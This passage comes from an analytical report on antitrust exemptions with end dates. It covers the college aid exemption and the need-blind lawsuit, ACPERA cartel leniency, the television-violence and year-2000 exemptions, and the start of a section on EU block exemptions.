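GAO's finding of no significant effect is weak. GAO had only one year of data from after the formula came into use, and it could not rule out a saving of $2,000 a year or an overcharge of $8,000. The price estimate also depended on the method. When GAO left out its enrollment variables, it found a statistically significant increase of $3,488. With another method, it found a small decrease that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. GAO warned that it might be too soon to judge the exemption and that its work was no substitute for an antitrust investigation.

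Congress also had not asked GAO to check whether the colleges met the exemption's condition. The report describes all 28 as having need-blind policies. To join the group, a college signed a certificate saying that it met the condition.

### What later renewals made of the study

The study found neither the benefits supporters had promised nor the harm critics had feared. The 2008 law did not ask for a second study with more years of data, as Congress might have done if it were using the exemption as an experiment. In April 2008, the House had voted to make the exemption permanent, even though GAO had said the evidence might be premature.

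In 2015, a supporter of renewal argued on the House floor that it was safe, citing both the study and the seven-year sunset (Congressional Record, 2015). By then the study was nine years old, and its latest data on what students paid were eleven years old. The sunset clause had become an argument for renewing the exemption without much scrutiny, because a later Congress could always review it.

That renewal narrowed the exemption slightly by removing colleges' permission to exchange financial data. NAICU's *Current Anti-Trust Exemption Continued* said colleges had never used this permission, but GAO had reported that three colleges tried it and gave up because it was burdensome and produced little useful information.

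### The lawsuit over need-blind admissions

On January 9, 2022, former students sued members of the group in a case first called *Henry v. Brown University*. The suit eventually covered 17 universities. The students argued that the universities had agreed to limit competition over aid and had never qualified for the exemption, because some of them favored the children of wealthy donors. Favoring an applicant because her parents might donate means considering her family's finances. The students also alleged that some colleges considered ability to pay when admitting transfer students or applicants from waiting lists.

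The universities replied that "need-blind" meant only ignoring whether an applicant needed aid. The Justice Department disputed their definition in a July 2022 filing, arguing that the condition also covered waitlisted and transfer students (The Brown Daily Herald, 2022). In August, Judge Matthew Kennelly refused to dismiss the case. He held that if even one member had considered applicants' finances, "none of the defendants [is] protected" (quoted in Daily Maverick).

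He repeated the point in January 2026 when he refused to rule for the universities without a trial. "The exemption protects agreements, not individual universities," he wrote, according to Beecher Local's *Elite private colleges can't cap off price-fixing collusion class action* (2026). Under that rule, a college that really was need-blind could lose its protection because of decisions in another college's admissions office, which it had no practical way to inspect. The group's certificates recorded each college's promise but could not protect the others if a promise was false.

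Kennelly also allowed claims from long before the suit. In his court, the four-year limit on antitrust suits starts when plaintiffs discover, or should have discovered, the injury. A student who gets a disappointing aid offer has no reason to suspect that colleges agreed on the formula behind it. For many of the universities, the class includes students from as far back as 2003, so companies relying on an exemption may need to keep their records for much longer than four years.

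### Settlements and a delayed trial

The University of Chicago settled in August 2023 and 11 other universities followed, for a total of about $319 million, according to Cities 92.9. Brown, which had left the group in 2012, paid $19.5 million. After legal fees, $220 million remained for the students, more than 74,000 of whom had filed claims by the spring of 2026 (Kennelly, *Order on Motion for Class Certification*, 2026). An even split would be about $3,000 per claimant. Payments began reaching students in August.

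Cornell, Georgetown, MIT, Notre Dame and the University of Pennsylvania have not settled. The students' economist estimates total damages at $685 million, according to Berger Montague (2026), one of the law firms representing the students. Trebling would raise that to about $2.1 billion, and the five universities could owe all of it, less what the other schools have paid to settle.

The economist's figure could be consistent with GAO's study. The legal writer Kit Yona puts the number of potential plaintiffs in the hundreds of thousands. If there were 200,000, an overcharge of $685 million would average about $3,400 each, or less than $900 a year over a four-year degree. GAO's margin of error was about $5,000 a year, so its study could easily have missed an overcharge of that size.

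The universities have not lost on the merits. Kennelly ruled that the agreement must be judged under the full rule of reason. He also rejected the claim that the universities had deliberately misled students, finding their statements consistent with good faith. The universities may not have known whether the agreement hurt anyone.

Judge Kennelly certified the class on June 1, 2026, after requiring a new lead lawyer because the original lawyers had misled him about a fee arrangement. On August 24, an appeals court agreed to review the certification. The trial was due to start in early November, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Litigation drags on in $2 billion price-fixing lawsuit against Penn* (2026). Kennelly then postponed it until the appeals court finishes its review, as Law360's *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds* reported.

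### Why Congress let the exemption end

Congress gave no official reason for letting the exemption end, but the lawsuit is the most likely explanation. By September 2022, anyone sponsoring a renewal would have had to defend 17 wealthy universities just after a federal judge and the Justice Department had questioned whether the schools qualified for it. That month, the law firm Perkins Coie was already telling clients that the exemption would soon end.

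Lack of time is a less convincing reason, because on the day the exemption expired, President Biden signed a stopgap bill that extended several other expiring laws. Congress could have extended the exemption in the same bill by adding one sentence, if enough members had wanted to.

The exemption also had few supporters, because it helped a small group of rich colleges and most private colleges could not use it. NAICU asked in 2017 for a five-year exemption covering all private nonprofit colleges. NAICU members that could not use the existing exemption had little to lose when it expired.

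### What the sunset did and what the lawsuit did

The students could have brought the same lawsuit even if Congress had made the exemption permanent in 1997. They sued more than eight months before it expired, over agreements the colleges had made while it was in force. The need-blind condition let them argue that the exemption did not cover those agreements, and their lawyers could demand internal documents that neither GAO nor a congressional committee had asked for.

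The sunset had a smaller effect, but it gave the Senate a chance to insist on the GAO study and kept the exemption temporary after three attempts to make it permanent. In 2022 it let Congress end the exemption by doing nothing, as Elbridge Gerry had hoped end dates would. The expiry ended it for all colleges, while the students' lawsuit could at most prove that these particular universities had broken the exemption's condition. Under a permanent exemption, a different group of colleges could still have started a new formula.

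Without the lawsuit, Congress would probably have renewed the exemption again. It had already done so four times, twice after a study that found no clear benefit. As the theory of capture predicts, the deadline had no effect until outsiders with money at stake produced evidence against the colleges.

The one-sentence sunset clause had no savings clause for past agreements. Kennelly nonetheless considered in 2026 whether the exemption covered the universities' earlier conduct. He rejected the exemption because of the need-blind condition, not because it had expired. This is modest reassurance for firms whose exemption ends without a savings clause, though it is only one judge's approach.

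### The colleges after expiry, and their defence

The group disbanded on November 4, 2022, five weeks after the exemption expired. The students then dropped their request for a court order against it because the group no longer existed, according to a ruling reproduced in *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (Burns and Kuenzi, 2025). By the time the group disbanded, the colleges had lost the exemption and faced a lawsuit that had survived an initial legal challenge, so the timing cannot show which mattered more. Some members had left years earlier, including Pennsylvania, which sent its resignation letter in January 2020.

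The best argument for the arrangement is that colleges with limited aid budgets should spend them on students who need the money. The House Judiciary Committee argued in 1997 that if colleges bid freely, the very top applicants would get more than they needed and others would get less or nothing. The committee also thought common principles helped colleges measure need more accurately in unusual cases. The colleges told GAO that their formula had not reduced price competition and that the average student received more aid under it.

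GAO's results support part of this defence. Need-based grants rose, apparently at the expense of other scholarships, the shift the committee wanted. But the clearest gains went to middle-income students, and the poorest students saw no significant increase in grants. The group also let its members award merit scholarships, so it never fully prevented the bidding the committee feared.

Disbanding did not necessarily change how much students pay. The group's consensus approach modified a formula from the College Board, a nonprofit association of schools and colleges. The College Board later adopted some of the group's changes, and each college can still choose the College Board's formula on its own. Comparing aid offers at former members and similar colleges, before and after 2022, would test the exemption better than GAO could in 2006, because many more years of data would be available.

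## The cartel leniency law: a sunset that Congress removed

In 2020, two years before the college aid exemption ended, Congress made another temporary antitrust law permanent. The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA) rewards a company that confesses to a cartel and then helps the victims sue. The company pays only the damages tied to its own sales, instead of triple damages for the whole cartel.

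ACPERA limits damages but does not exempt cooperation between rivals from antitrust law. The cartel remains illegal and a company must admit a crime to qualify, so rivals that want to keep working together get nothing from it. Its history still matters here because, for 16 years, companies had to decide whether to confess under a law with an expiry date. A confession can't be taken back, and the promised benefit may not arrive for years.

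### What a confession earns

The Justice Department's leniency program covers only the first cartel member to confess and cooperate. That company and its cooperating executives escape prosecution. A company can ask for a *marker*, which holds its place in line, often for 30 days, while its lawyers investigate. The department then signs a conditional leniency agreement, which it usually makes final only after prosecuting the other members.

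Before 2004, a company that confessed to joining a cartel could avoid criminal prosecution but made civil suits more likely, because victims almost always sue once they learn of a cartel. Suppose four companies with equal sales overcharge their customers by $40 million. Trebling raises the damages to $120 million, and the company that confessed could owe all of it. ACPERA caps its share at $10 million, plus legal costs. The other three remain liable for triple damages on all four companies' sales, so the victims can still recover the full $120 million.

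In return, *Public Law 108-237* (2004) requires the company to give the plaintiffs "satisfactory cooperation," as determined by a judge. The company must tell them everything relevant it knows, hand over its documents and do its best to make employees available to testify.

The end date applied only to the civil leniency provisions. The same act permanently raised the maximum corporate fine from $10 million to $100 million and the maximum prison term from three years to ten. It also limited, with no end date, the antitrust damages that organizations writing technical standards could owe. These choices do not appear to follow a consistent principle.

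### From five years to permanence

| Date | What happened | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2004 | The act became law | June 22, 2009 |
| June 19, 2009 | Congress added one year | June 22, 2010 |
| June 9, 2010 | Congress added ten years and amended the act | June 22, 2020 |
| June 22, 2020 | The damages limit expired | None |
| October 1, 2020 | Congress revived the limit and repealed the sunset | Permanent |

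The 2009 law was a clean extension, signed three days before the deadline. Representative Darrell Issa asked colleagues to use the extra year "wisely to review and reauthorize" the act, in a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement And Reform Act Of 2004 Extension Act* (2009).

Members of Congress used the one-year extension to review the law. According to the Congressional Record's *Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Extension Act* (2010), the sponsors consulted the Justice Department, the American Bar Association, academics, and representatives of plaintiffs, leniency applicants and whistleblowers. The resulting law required judges to consider whether a company had cooperated promptly, protected more companies against a future expiry, and ordered a GAO study. This is one of the better examples of a deadline producing a real review. Unlike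 the ten-week extension of CISA 2015, the one-year extension gave members enough time to consult people and draft changes.

The study should have come before the renewal, though. Congress renewed the act for ten years and asked GAO to report within one, so the next deadline was nine years after the findings. The bill's title still described a five-year extension when the House debated it. A five-year term would have required a decision in 2015, while the study was still fairly recent.

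In 2020 Congress missed the deadline even though its members had almost nothing to disagree about. On June 25, three days after the damages limit expired, the House and Senate each passed their own bill to repeal the sunset, with identical text, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Applauds Congressional Passage Of Reauthorization Of The Antitrust Criminal*. But neither chamber went on to pass the other's bill, so the president had no bill to sign.

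The June bills also had two drafting problems. They repealed the sunset clause after it had taken effect, without stating that the expired provisions were back in force. They also repealed the savings clause, which was in the same section, so companies that had applied earlier could have lost their clearest protection. In July the Senate passed a second bill that fixed both problems. Congress put the corrected text into a stopgap spending bill, which President Trump signed on October 1.

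### Companies that had already applied

The original savings clause covered companies that had signed a leniency agreement before the expiry date. A company with only a marker could have confessed, begun collecting evidence against itself, and then lost the damages limit because its agreement was not signed in time.

Congress closed that gap with *Public Law 111-190* (2010), which keeps the act's provisions in effect after expiry for anyone who received a marker on or before the expiry date, if that marker later results in an executed antitrust leniency agreement.

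The leniency clause protected companies that had entered the program before expiry, even for cooperation they had yet to give, whereas the savings clause in CISA 2015 protects actions taken before expiry. A company with a marker from June 2020 could help plaintiffs for the next five years and still claim the limit. A similar clause in an AI exemption would protect Alder and Birch's eight-year agreement for its full length if they signed it before the exemption expired.

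Companies that came forward during the gap had no such assurance at the time. The law firm Nixon Peabody reported on June 25, in *The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act expires* (2020), that the act had lapsed. In October, Congress declared the expired sections "revived and restored" in the *Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Permanent Extension Act* (2020), which expressly covered anyone who received a marker on or after June 23. A company that confessed in August therefore got the benefit explicitly, whereas companies had to infer it from a changed date after the 2026 renewal of CISA 2015.

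### What GAO could measure

GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011) compared the six fiscal years before the act became law with the six after, leaving out 2004 itself.

| | 1998–2003 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency applications | 78 | 81 |
| Successful applications | 54 | 56 |
| Successful "Type A" applications | 17 | 33 |

Officials told GAO that the number of applications was the best indicator of the act's effect, and it barely changed. The Justice Department pointed out that the result depends on the years chosen. Applications rose 11 percent when comparing the three years before and after the act, and 22 percent when comparing five years. But successful applications fell 14 percent in the three-year comparison.

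Applications had also jumped before the act passed, from about 11 a year to 25 in 2003, and officials didn't know why. They stayed at 25 a year in 2004 and 2005, but 19 of the 2005 applications failed or were withdrawn, most because no crime had taken place. Officials said companies had rushed to report even borderline conduct, possibly to get the new damages limit. The average for 2006 to 2009 was about 13 a year, only slightly above the level before the jump.

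Type A applications, in which a company reports a cartel that the department knew nothing about, nearly doubled. A limit on damages should matter most for these applications, because a company nobody suspects can avoid lawsuits by keeping quiet, while a company already under investigation has less to lose by confessing. The increase is probably too large to be chance, but the damages limit may not have caused it. More countries had adopted leniency programs, which gave members of international cartels another reason to race to confess.

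The act's own penalties are another possible cause. Possible prison sentences of ten years took effect on the same day as the damages limit, and the department introduced markers in the same year, so comparing the years before and after 2004 cannot separate the effects of the three changes. GAO concluded that it could not establish what the act had caused, and it also could not tell how many cartels the act had prevented from forming.

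GAO interviewed 15 defense lawyers about 18 successful applications. All of them ranked prison or corporate fines above civil damages as a reason to confess. For the 14 applications made before the act, the lawyers said the threat of civil damages had been greatly important in three, moderately in two, slightly in seven and irrelevant in two. Lawyers for the four later applicants all said the damages limit had encouraged their clients, though less than the threat of criminal penalties had. GAO described the overall effect as slightly positive.

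Those interviews left out companies that considered confessing and decided against it, which matter most for measuring deterrence, because GAO could find only applicants whose identities were public. To compensate, it also interviewed three lawyers with long experience of leniency cases, but three lawyers can't show how common such decisions were.

### Whether the end date deterred confessions

In 2010, Senator Patrick Leahy wanted to make the act permanent. He accepted a ten-year extension because it would still give applicants certainty that the "rules of the game will not suddenly shift underneath them", according to the Congressional Record's *Extension of Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004* (2010). Private cartel cases often take years, so a company that confessed in 2008 might still be helping plaintiffs in 2012. If the damages limit expired in between, the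 company would owe triple damages to the plaintiffs it had already given evidence to.

But the savings clause already prevented that for any company with a signed agreement and, from 2010, for any company with a marker. Companies that had not yet come forward stood to lose from the end date, which gave them a reason to hurry. The companies with the best reason to hesitate were those that could get a marker before the 2009 deadline but might not finish the paperwork in time, and there were probably few of them.

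GAO's data offer little support for a large deterrent effect. If the damages limit only slightly influenced most applicants, the chance of losing it should have influenced them even less. Applications did fall to four in fiscal year 2010, when the act was months from expiring for the second time. That drop fits Leahy's worry, but it covers one year and very few applications, and a company that feared losing the benefit should have applied before June rather than stayed away.

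The gap in 2020 was a more serious threat, since a company that confessed in July had no damages limit to rely on. But a company that waited for Congress risked another cartel member asking for a marker first, which would cost it both its protection from prosecution and its chance at the damages limit. Within three days of the expiry, both chambers had also voted to make the law permanent, so a lawyer could reasonably expect the limit to return. Probably few companies that had already decided to confess changed their minds.

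The end date could have done more harm among cartels that nobody was about to report. A price fixer has more reason to worry that a partner will confess in five or ten years if confessing will still limit the partner's damages. A permanent limit should therefore make cartels a little less stable. This effect is plausible but would be very hard to detect.

### The faults that remained

The argument against making the act permanent is that Congress gave up its best occasion to repair it. GAO had found that lawyers disagreed about when cooperation should begin and end, and how much a company had to provide. Seven of 10 plaintiffs' lawyers said they needed cooperation early and, if necessary, through trial, while 8 of 11 defense lawyers explained why they might delay it or worried about how long the duty would last. One defense lawyer said he might advise a client that sold mostly overseas to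 wait and see whether the judge dismissed the case.

Such a delay can defeat the purpose of the bargain, because plaintiffs often need an insider's evidence to get past a motion to dismiss. In 2009 a federal court refused to make a leniency applicant identify itself and cooperate. It read the act as having courts judge an applicant's cooperation when they decide liability and damages, but most cases settle before then.

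The 2010 amendment on promptness helped somewhat. Seven plaintiffs' lawyers told GAO what effect they had seen. Three reported earlier cooperation and a fourth reported less tension, while the others described mixed results, no effect or continuing delays. Some of the delays occurred because the Justice Department, to protect its criminal cases, had asked courts to pause evidence-gathering in civil suits.

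The Senate passed its June 2020 bill without debate, and the October law left the cooperation duties unchanged. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* still requires "satisfactory cooperation" without specifying when it starts or ends. Plaintiffs' lawyers who wanted clearer duties could no longer rely on a deadline to bring the subject back to Congress.

That cost is real but probably modest. In five of the 17 civil cases GAO examined, the two sides had written their own agreements on what the company would provide and when. Some lawyers on both sides liked the vagueness, because a company unsure what a judge would require had reason to offer more. The act also carries little risk of capture. It makes cartels easier to break up, so the companies it rewards are not using it to protect high prices.

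Congress can still amend a permanent law, and it soon amended this one. GAO's main suggestion in 2011 was to give employees a legal remedy if their employers punished them for reporting a cartel. Congress added one in December 2020, less than three months after it repealed the sunset. It took nine years to act on the suggestion, even though the act had an end date for nearly all of that time.

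## One-time exemptions for television violence and the year-2000 computer problem

Congress gave two antitrust exemptions one fixed term each and let both expire on schedule. The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave broadcasters and cable companies three years to agree on guidelines about violence. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 protected companies that worked together to prevent computer failures when the year 2000 arrived, and covered what they did before July 14, 2001. Unlike television violence, the computer problem had a known end.

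### The "arms race" in television violence

In the 1980s Senator Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, turned on a motel television and saw an actor being cut in half with a chain saw. He asked the networks about violence, and one executive told him that antitrust law barred rivals from meeting to discuss it. Simon (1989), in *Reducing Violence on Television*, traced his bill to that conversation.

The executive had some reason to be cautious. The National Association of Broadcasters once had a code for both programs and advertising, and in 1979 the Justice Department sued over the advertising rules. One of them barred commercials shorter than a minute from promoting more than one product. The department argued that such rules drove up the price of airtime, and in 1982 a court held this one illegal per se. The association settled and scrapped the whole code, including its limits on violence,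 because it feared more suits.

Simon believed that the networks were now in an "arms race", with each afraid to cut violence alone and lose viewers. The evidence was mixed. A University of Pennsylvania study released in January 1994 found that violent programs consistently had lower ratings than nonviolent ones (Walsh, 1994, *Plan To Rate TV Violence in the Works*). If that is right, a network could have cut violence without waiting for its rivals. But violent shows were cheap to make and easy to sell abroad (Schlegel, 1993, *The Television Violence Act of 1990*), and an agreement among American networks would not change that.

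### Three years to write guidelines

Simon introduced his first bill in 1986. The House approved a version by 399 to 18 in August 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* (1989). The Senate wanted the bill to cover drug use and sexually explicit material too, but the final act covered only violence. President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 1, 1990.

The television violence exemption, which appears in the U.S. Congress' *2014 US Code* (2014), protected "any joint discussion, consideration, review, action, or agreement" among people in the television industry who were "developing and disseminating voluntary guidelines" to reduce the harm from violence. It did not cover anything that resulted in a boycott, and it applied only to conduct in the three years from December 1, 1990.

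This wording made a savings clause unnecessary. The end date applied to when the conduct took place, so a meeting in 1992 would still be protected if somebody sued over it in 1995. The exemption covered only writing and distributing guidelines, so the networks could not jointly refuse to buy from a studio that ignored the guidelines. The act did not require anyone to meet, and no agency could enforce the guidelines.

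| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1, 1990 | The exemption began |
| December 1992 | ABC, CBS and NBC issued joint standards |
| June 1993 | Independent stations adopted guidelines, and four networks agreed to run warnings |
| August 2, 1993 | Simon gave the industry 60 days to improve |
| December 1, 1993 | The exemption expired |
| January 25, 1994 | The Justice Department cleared the independent stations' program |
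| Early February 1994 | Broadcast and cable networks announced independent monitors |

According to Schlegel, the networks did not meet until December 1992, two years into the window, and then under pressure from Simon. The Daily Bruin (1996) reported that they issued 15 guidelines. The guidelines ruled out glamorizing violence or using it to shock, and limited scenes that showed ingenious ways of hurting people or that children might imitate.

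In June 1993 the four main networks, now including Fox, agreed to run warnings before violent programs. They reached the deal in six weeks and announced it the day before a House hearing on television violence. They wanted to head off a rating system or a chip that would let parents block violent shows, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Networks Agree to TV Violence Warnings* (1993). Each network would decide which of its programs needed a warning. The deal did not cover cable, but about a month later 15 cable channels announced that they would run warnings too.

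### Simon's verdict and the critics'

Simon was not satisfied, and in August 1993 he told an industry conference in Beverly Hills that he would push for legislation unless he saw progress within 60 days. He wanted a committee of respected citizens to report each year on whether violence was rising or falling on each network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Industry Warned* (1993). He later gave the industry until January 1, 1994. His spokesman said it had looked as if nothing would happen by then.

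The monitoring plan that the industry announced about a month later pleased Simon much more. He called it "a real turn in our culture" and said he would resist legislation in that Congress. Others thought the networks were stalling. Arnold Fege of the National PTA, which represents parents and teachers, said they wanted to "get legislators off their backs" (Walsh, 1994, *Television Industry To Monitor Violence*). Nine bills on television violence were pending in Congress at the time.

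Writing before the exemption expired, Schlegel doubted that the guidelines would change much. The networks had not defined violence and would decide for themselves what counted as "excessive", and some children might watch a program because it carried a warning. She also objected to the exemption itself, which she saw as a way for the government to influence what broadcasters showed. She quoted a New York Times editorial that called the act a velvet glove because it offered voluntary talks with an implied threat of tougher laws if they failed.

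Her free speech objection is serious, and it makes the act hard to judge as an antitrust measure. The networks may have cooperated because the exemption made it safe, or because they feared what Congress would do if they didn't.

### Cooperation after the exemption expired

Two weeks before the exemption ended, the Association of Independent Television Stations (1993) asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, saying that expiry "may impede our efforts". The association wanted to keep discussing violence with stations and program suppliers, collect data on what stations showed and coordinate a series of antiviolence messages. All of its member stations and 53 others had adopted its guidelines or had similar policies of their own.

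In its *Response To The Association Of Independent Television Stations, Inc.'s Request* (1994), the Department of Justice said it had no intention of challenging any of this. It compared the guidelines to ordinary industry standards, which courts judge under the rule of reason. It thought the guidelines might even help competition, because parents who trusted them might let their children watch more television. The 1982 case was different because the advertising rules had raised prices.

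If the department's reasoning in 1994 was right, it would also have been right in 1990, and a letter then might have given the stations most of the protection that the exemption did. A letter could not have stopped a private suit, but the most likely private plaintiff was a studio claiming that stations had boycotted its shows, and the exemption never protected boycotts. The 1994 letter came eight weeks after the exemption expired, and the stations' correspondence with the department does not show whether they paused any of their work in the meantime.

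ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox also kept working together, jointly paying the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) $500,000 a year for a three-year study of their programs. The cable industry spent $3.3 million on a separate study by Mediascope, a nonprofit group. Simon would have accepted a single monitor, but broadcast and cable executives had been adversaries for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A New Effort Under Way to Define Violence on TV* (1994).

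UCLA found frequent problems in only 10 of 121 prime-time series in the 1994–95 season and in 23 of 161 made-for-television movies. Of the films originally made for theaters, 42 percent raised concerns. UCLA praised the networks for reducing gratuitous violence but found that they often failed to run warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV Networks' Handling of Violence Praised by Study* (1995). The UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997) reported further improvement in the second year.

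These results are encouraging, but they can't show how much the guidelines achieved. The networks paid for the study, which began almost two years after they issued their standards and so has no comparable figures from before. Programs may also have become less violent because Congress was threatening to act.

In February 1996, Congress required new television sets larger than 13 inches to contain a blocking device, known as the V-chip, and gave the industry a year to create the ratings that the chip would read. The industry created labels based on age. After parents' groups and members of Congress complained, most of the industry agreed in 1997 to add letters for violence, sex and language. In return, key members of Congress promised to leave television content alone for at least three years. NBC refused to join. The industry negotiated both rating plans after the exemption had expired.

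In 1999 the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a new exemption covering violence in entertainment more broadly. It would have protected companies that enforced their guidelines as well as those that wrote them, but it never became law. Senator Patrick Leahy said at a hearing that the industry did not need it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Senate Hearing 106-1048*, 2001). The Federal Trade Commission (2000) agreed that antitrust law was no serious obstacle to reasonable limits on marketing violent products to children. Its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, suggested that companies worried about antitrust law ask the agency for an advisory opinion. The opinion would approve one specific program, so it would be less likely than an exemption to protect too much. Pitofsky would worry only if companies moved toward joint boycotts, such as refusing to supply a shop that sold violent games to children.

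### A computer failure with a date

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In December 1999, a billing program might calculate that a payment due the next month was 99 years late. Companies could not solve the problem separately, because a bank that had repaired its own software could still fail if the firm that processed its payments had not.

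Congress acted on the year-2000 problem much faster than it had on television violence. A congressman introduced the White House's bill on July 30, 1998, and two others offered a rival version a week later with the support of 55 industry groups, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. President Clinton signed a Senate bill on October 19, less than three months after the first House bill, whereas Simon had needed four years for his television bill. The fixed deadline probably helped, but the companies also wanted this law, while the networks had said they didn't need theirs.

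The antitrust exemption in the U.S. Congress' *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) allowed companies to help each other correct or avoid date failures and to share information that would help prevent the effects of those failures. It expressly included "making and implementing an agreement", so it went further than the television exemption, which covered only guidelines. It applied to both state and federal antitrust laws.

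The year-2000 exemption covered only conduct "solely for the purpose of" dealing with the date problem. It did not cover boycotts, dividing markets, or fixing prices or output, and Congress told courts to interpret it narrowly. Two banks could therefore share a repair for their cash machine software or agree on a weekend to test payments between them, but they could not agree on a higher withdrawal fee to pay for the repairs.

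The exemption covered conduct after October 19, 1998, and before July 14, 2001, which left more than 18 months for late repairs after January 1, 2000. Some errors would not appear until after that date. For instance, a program that did not treat 2000 as a leap year would fail on February 29.

Congress gave other parts of the act their own dates. The government's power to run working groups with outside organizations ended on December 31, 2000, and a public website had to stay up until July 14, 2002. The act protected statements about readiness made as early as July 14, 1998, but its antitrust exemption was not retroactive, so rivals who had started working together that summer had no exemption until October.

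### How much companies used the year-2000 exemption

There is little public evidence that companies relied on the exemption, but this doesn't show that they ignored it, because the act did not require them to report what they did under it. The president's Year 2000 Council had to publish the names of people who attended its working groups, but a private meeting between two utilities would have left no such record. Clinton (1998), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, urged trade associations to collect information from their members and share it. Those that did may have relied on the exemption, or may have thought the exchange was legal without it.

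Companies probably worried more about being sued over inaccurate statements than about antitrust. Several industries told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that they hesitated to share information because someone might sue them if it turned out to be wrong. A company that wrongly announced its software was ready could face claims from every customer who had relied on the announcement. The act addressed this risk separately from antitrust, generally requiring a plaintiff to show by clear and convincing evidence that a company making its own statement knew it was false, meant to mislead, or was reckless about its accuracy.

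Companies that did worry about antitrust could have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the television stations had, so some of the cooperation might have gone ahead without a statute.

The date change caused few serious failures, but the antitrust exemption should not get much credit for that. Companies had strong reasons to repair their own systems, many had begun long before October 1998, and nobody can observe how much less information they would have shared without the exemption.

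### Did the deadlines hurry anyone?

The television networks used up two thirds of their exemption window before they agreed on anything. They may have waited because they had time, or they may not have wanted an agreement, since in 1990 they had said that they did not need the act because they had their own standards departments. If they did not want an agreement, a one-year window might have produced nothing.

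Fear of legislation seems to have mattered more to the industry than the loss of antitrust protection. If the end of the exemption had been the main pressure, the industry should have rushed to finish in the autumn of 1993. Instead, it issued its standards a year before the deadline, agreed on warnings just before a congressional hearing, and announced the monitors two months after its protection had ended. The monitoring plan is the strongest evidence, because the industry did what Simon most wanted when it no longer had an exemption.

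The record is not enough to fully separate the effect of the exemption's legal deadline from that of political pressure. In 1990, Senator Paul Simon had challenged the industry to reduce violence by December 1993, so his deadline coincided with the legal one. Pressure was also growing from others, including the new attorney general, who wanted less violence on television. There was also no similar industry with a permanent exemption to use as a comparison.

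In the computer case, the legal deadline is very unlikely to have hurried anyone, because the computers would fail 18 months before it. Congress's timing was a bigger risk, because a company whose lawyers insisted on an exemption before any talks with rivals would have had only 14 months left to find faults, repair them and test the repairs. Whether any company waited for the act is unknown.

### When a single window is enough

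A one-time exemption with a fixed end date works when rivals will no longer need to act together after that date, and when Congress can predict this with some confidence. The year-2000 exemption met both conditions. Congress knew when the failures would come, added time for stragglers, and had no reason to revisit the exemption. The threat of cyberattacks has no predictable end, which is one reason Congress repeatedly has to consider renewing CISA 2015.

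The television exemption only partly met the first condition. Writing guidelines was a finite task, and each network could then follow them on its own. But the independent stations wanted to keep consulting one another, the networks wanted a joint monitor, and the V-chip soon required a rating system that nobody had planned for in 1990.

That work survived the expiry because ordinary antitrust law mostly allowed it. The Justice Department's approval depended on each station choosing its own programs. If the networks had instead agreed never to show violent films before 10 p.m., the agreement would have limited what rivals offered their viewers, and the networks would have needed an exemption for as long as they kept to it. The end of a three-year exemption could then have ended the agreement, however well it was working.

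The year-2000 exemption may hardly have needed an end date. It protected only conduct aimed solely at the date problem, so it had very little left to protect once the repairs were finished, and a permanent version would probably have done no harm. An exemption for reducing television violence would never run out of uses, so its end date did limit what the industry could do, but Congress had no good way to choose that date.

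## European block exemptions: expiry with a formal evaluation

The European Union also sets end dates for antitrust exemptions, but an agency, the European Commission, decides whether to renew them after publishing an evaluation. The Commission is the EU's executive and also enforces its competition law. A *block exemption* is a regulation that exempts a category of agreements, such as technology licenses or shared container ships, usually for a fixed term. Companies can still defend an individual agreement after the block exemption ends, so they have less to lose from expiry than many American companies would.

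### The four conditions

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Article 101(3) allows exceptions. Suppose two shipping lines want to run a joint service between Rotterdam and Lagos. If their agreement restricts competition, it has to meet four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The lines might be able to offer weekly sailings together but only monthly ones apart.
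- Customers get a fair share of the benefit, through lower prices or better service.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
- The lines cannot use the agreement to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the services.

Until 2004, companies could submit an agreement to the Commission and gain immunity from fines. Now they *self-assess*, deciding with their lawyers whether an agreement meets the conditions. The Commission, a national competition authority or a court may later disagree, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide sales.

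A block exemption spares companies most of this work. The European Commission's *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2010), on insurance, calls such regulations "safe harbours". O'Melveny's *European Commission promotes Data Licensing and Joint Negotiations in Newly Updated Rules* (2026) explains that the law presumes covered agreements to be good for competition, while guidelines help companies assess agreements that aren't covered. The Commission can still withdraw protection from a particular agreement that causes harm.

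The Council, where ministers from the national governments meet, gives the Commission the power to exempt a category of agreements. For shipping, the Council limited each exemption to five years but allowed extensions, according to the European Commission's *The Consortia Block Exemption Regulation ("Consortia BER")*. The Commission handles renewals itself.

Under its "evaluate first" policy, the Commission reviews an exemption before it expires. It asks whether the exemption achieved its aims, whether the benefits justified the costs, whether anyone still needs it, whether it fits with other policies, and whether EU action achieved more than member states could have alone.

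### Shipping lines that share ships

A regular container service between Asia and Europe needs a fleet of large ships, so shipping lines (*carriers*) often run one together, in a *consortium*. In the simplest kind, the carriers swap space on each other's ships. In a vessel-sharing agreement, each carrier contributes ships to a joint service and gets space in proportion. In an alliance, they pool ships across several routes.

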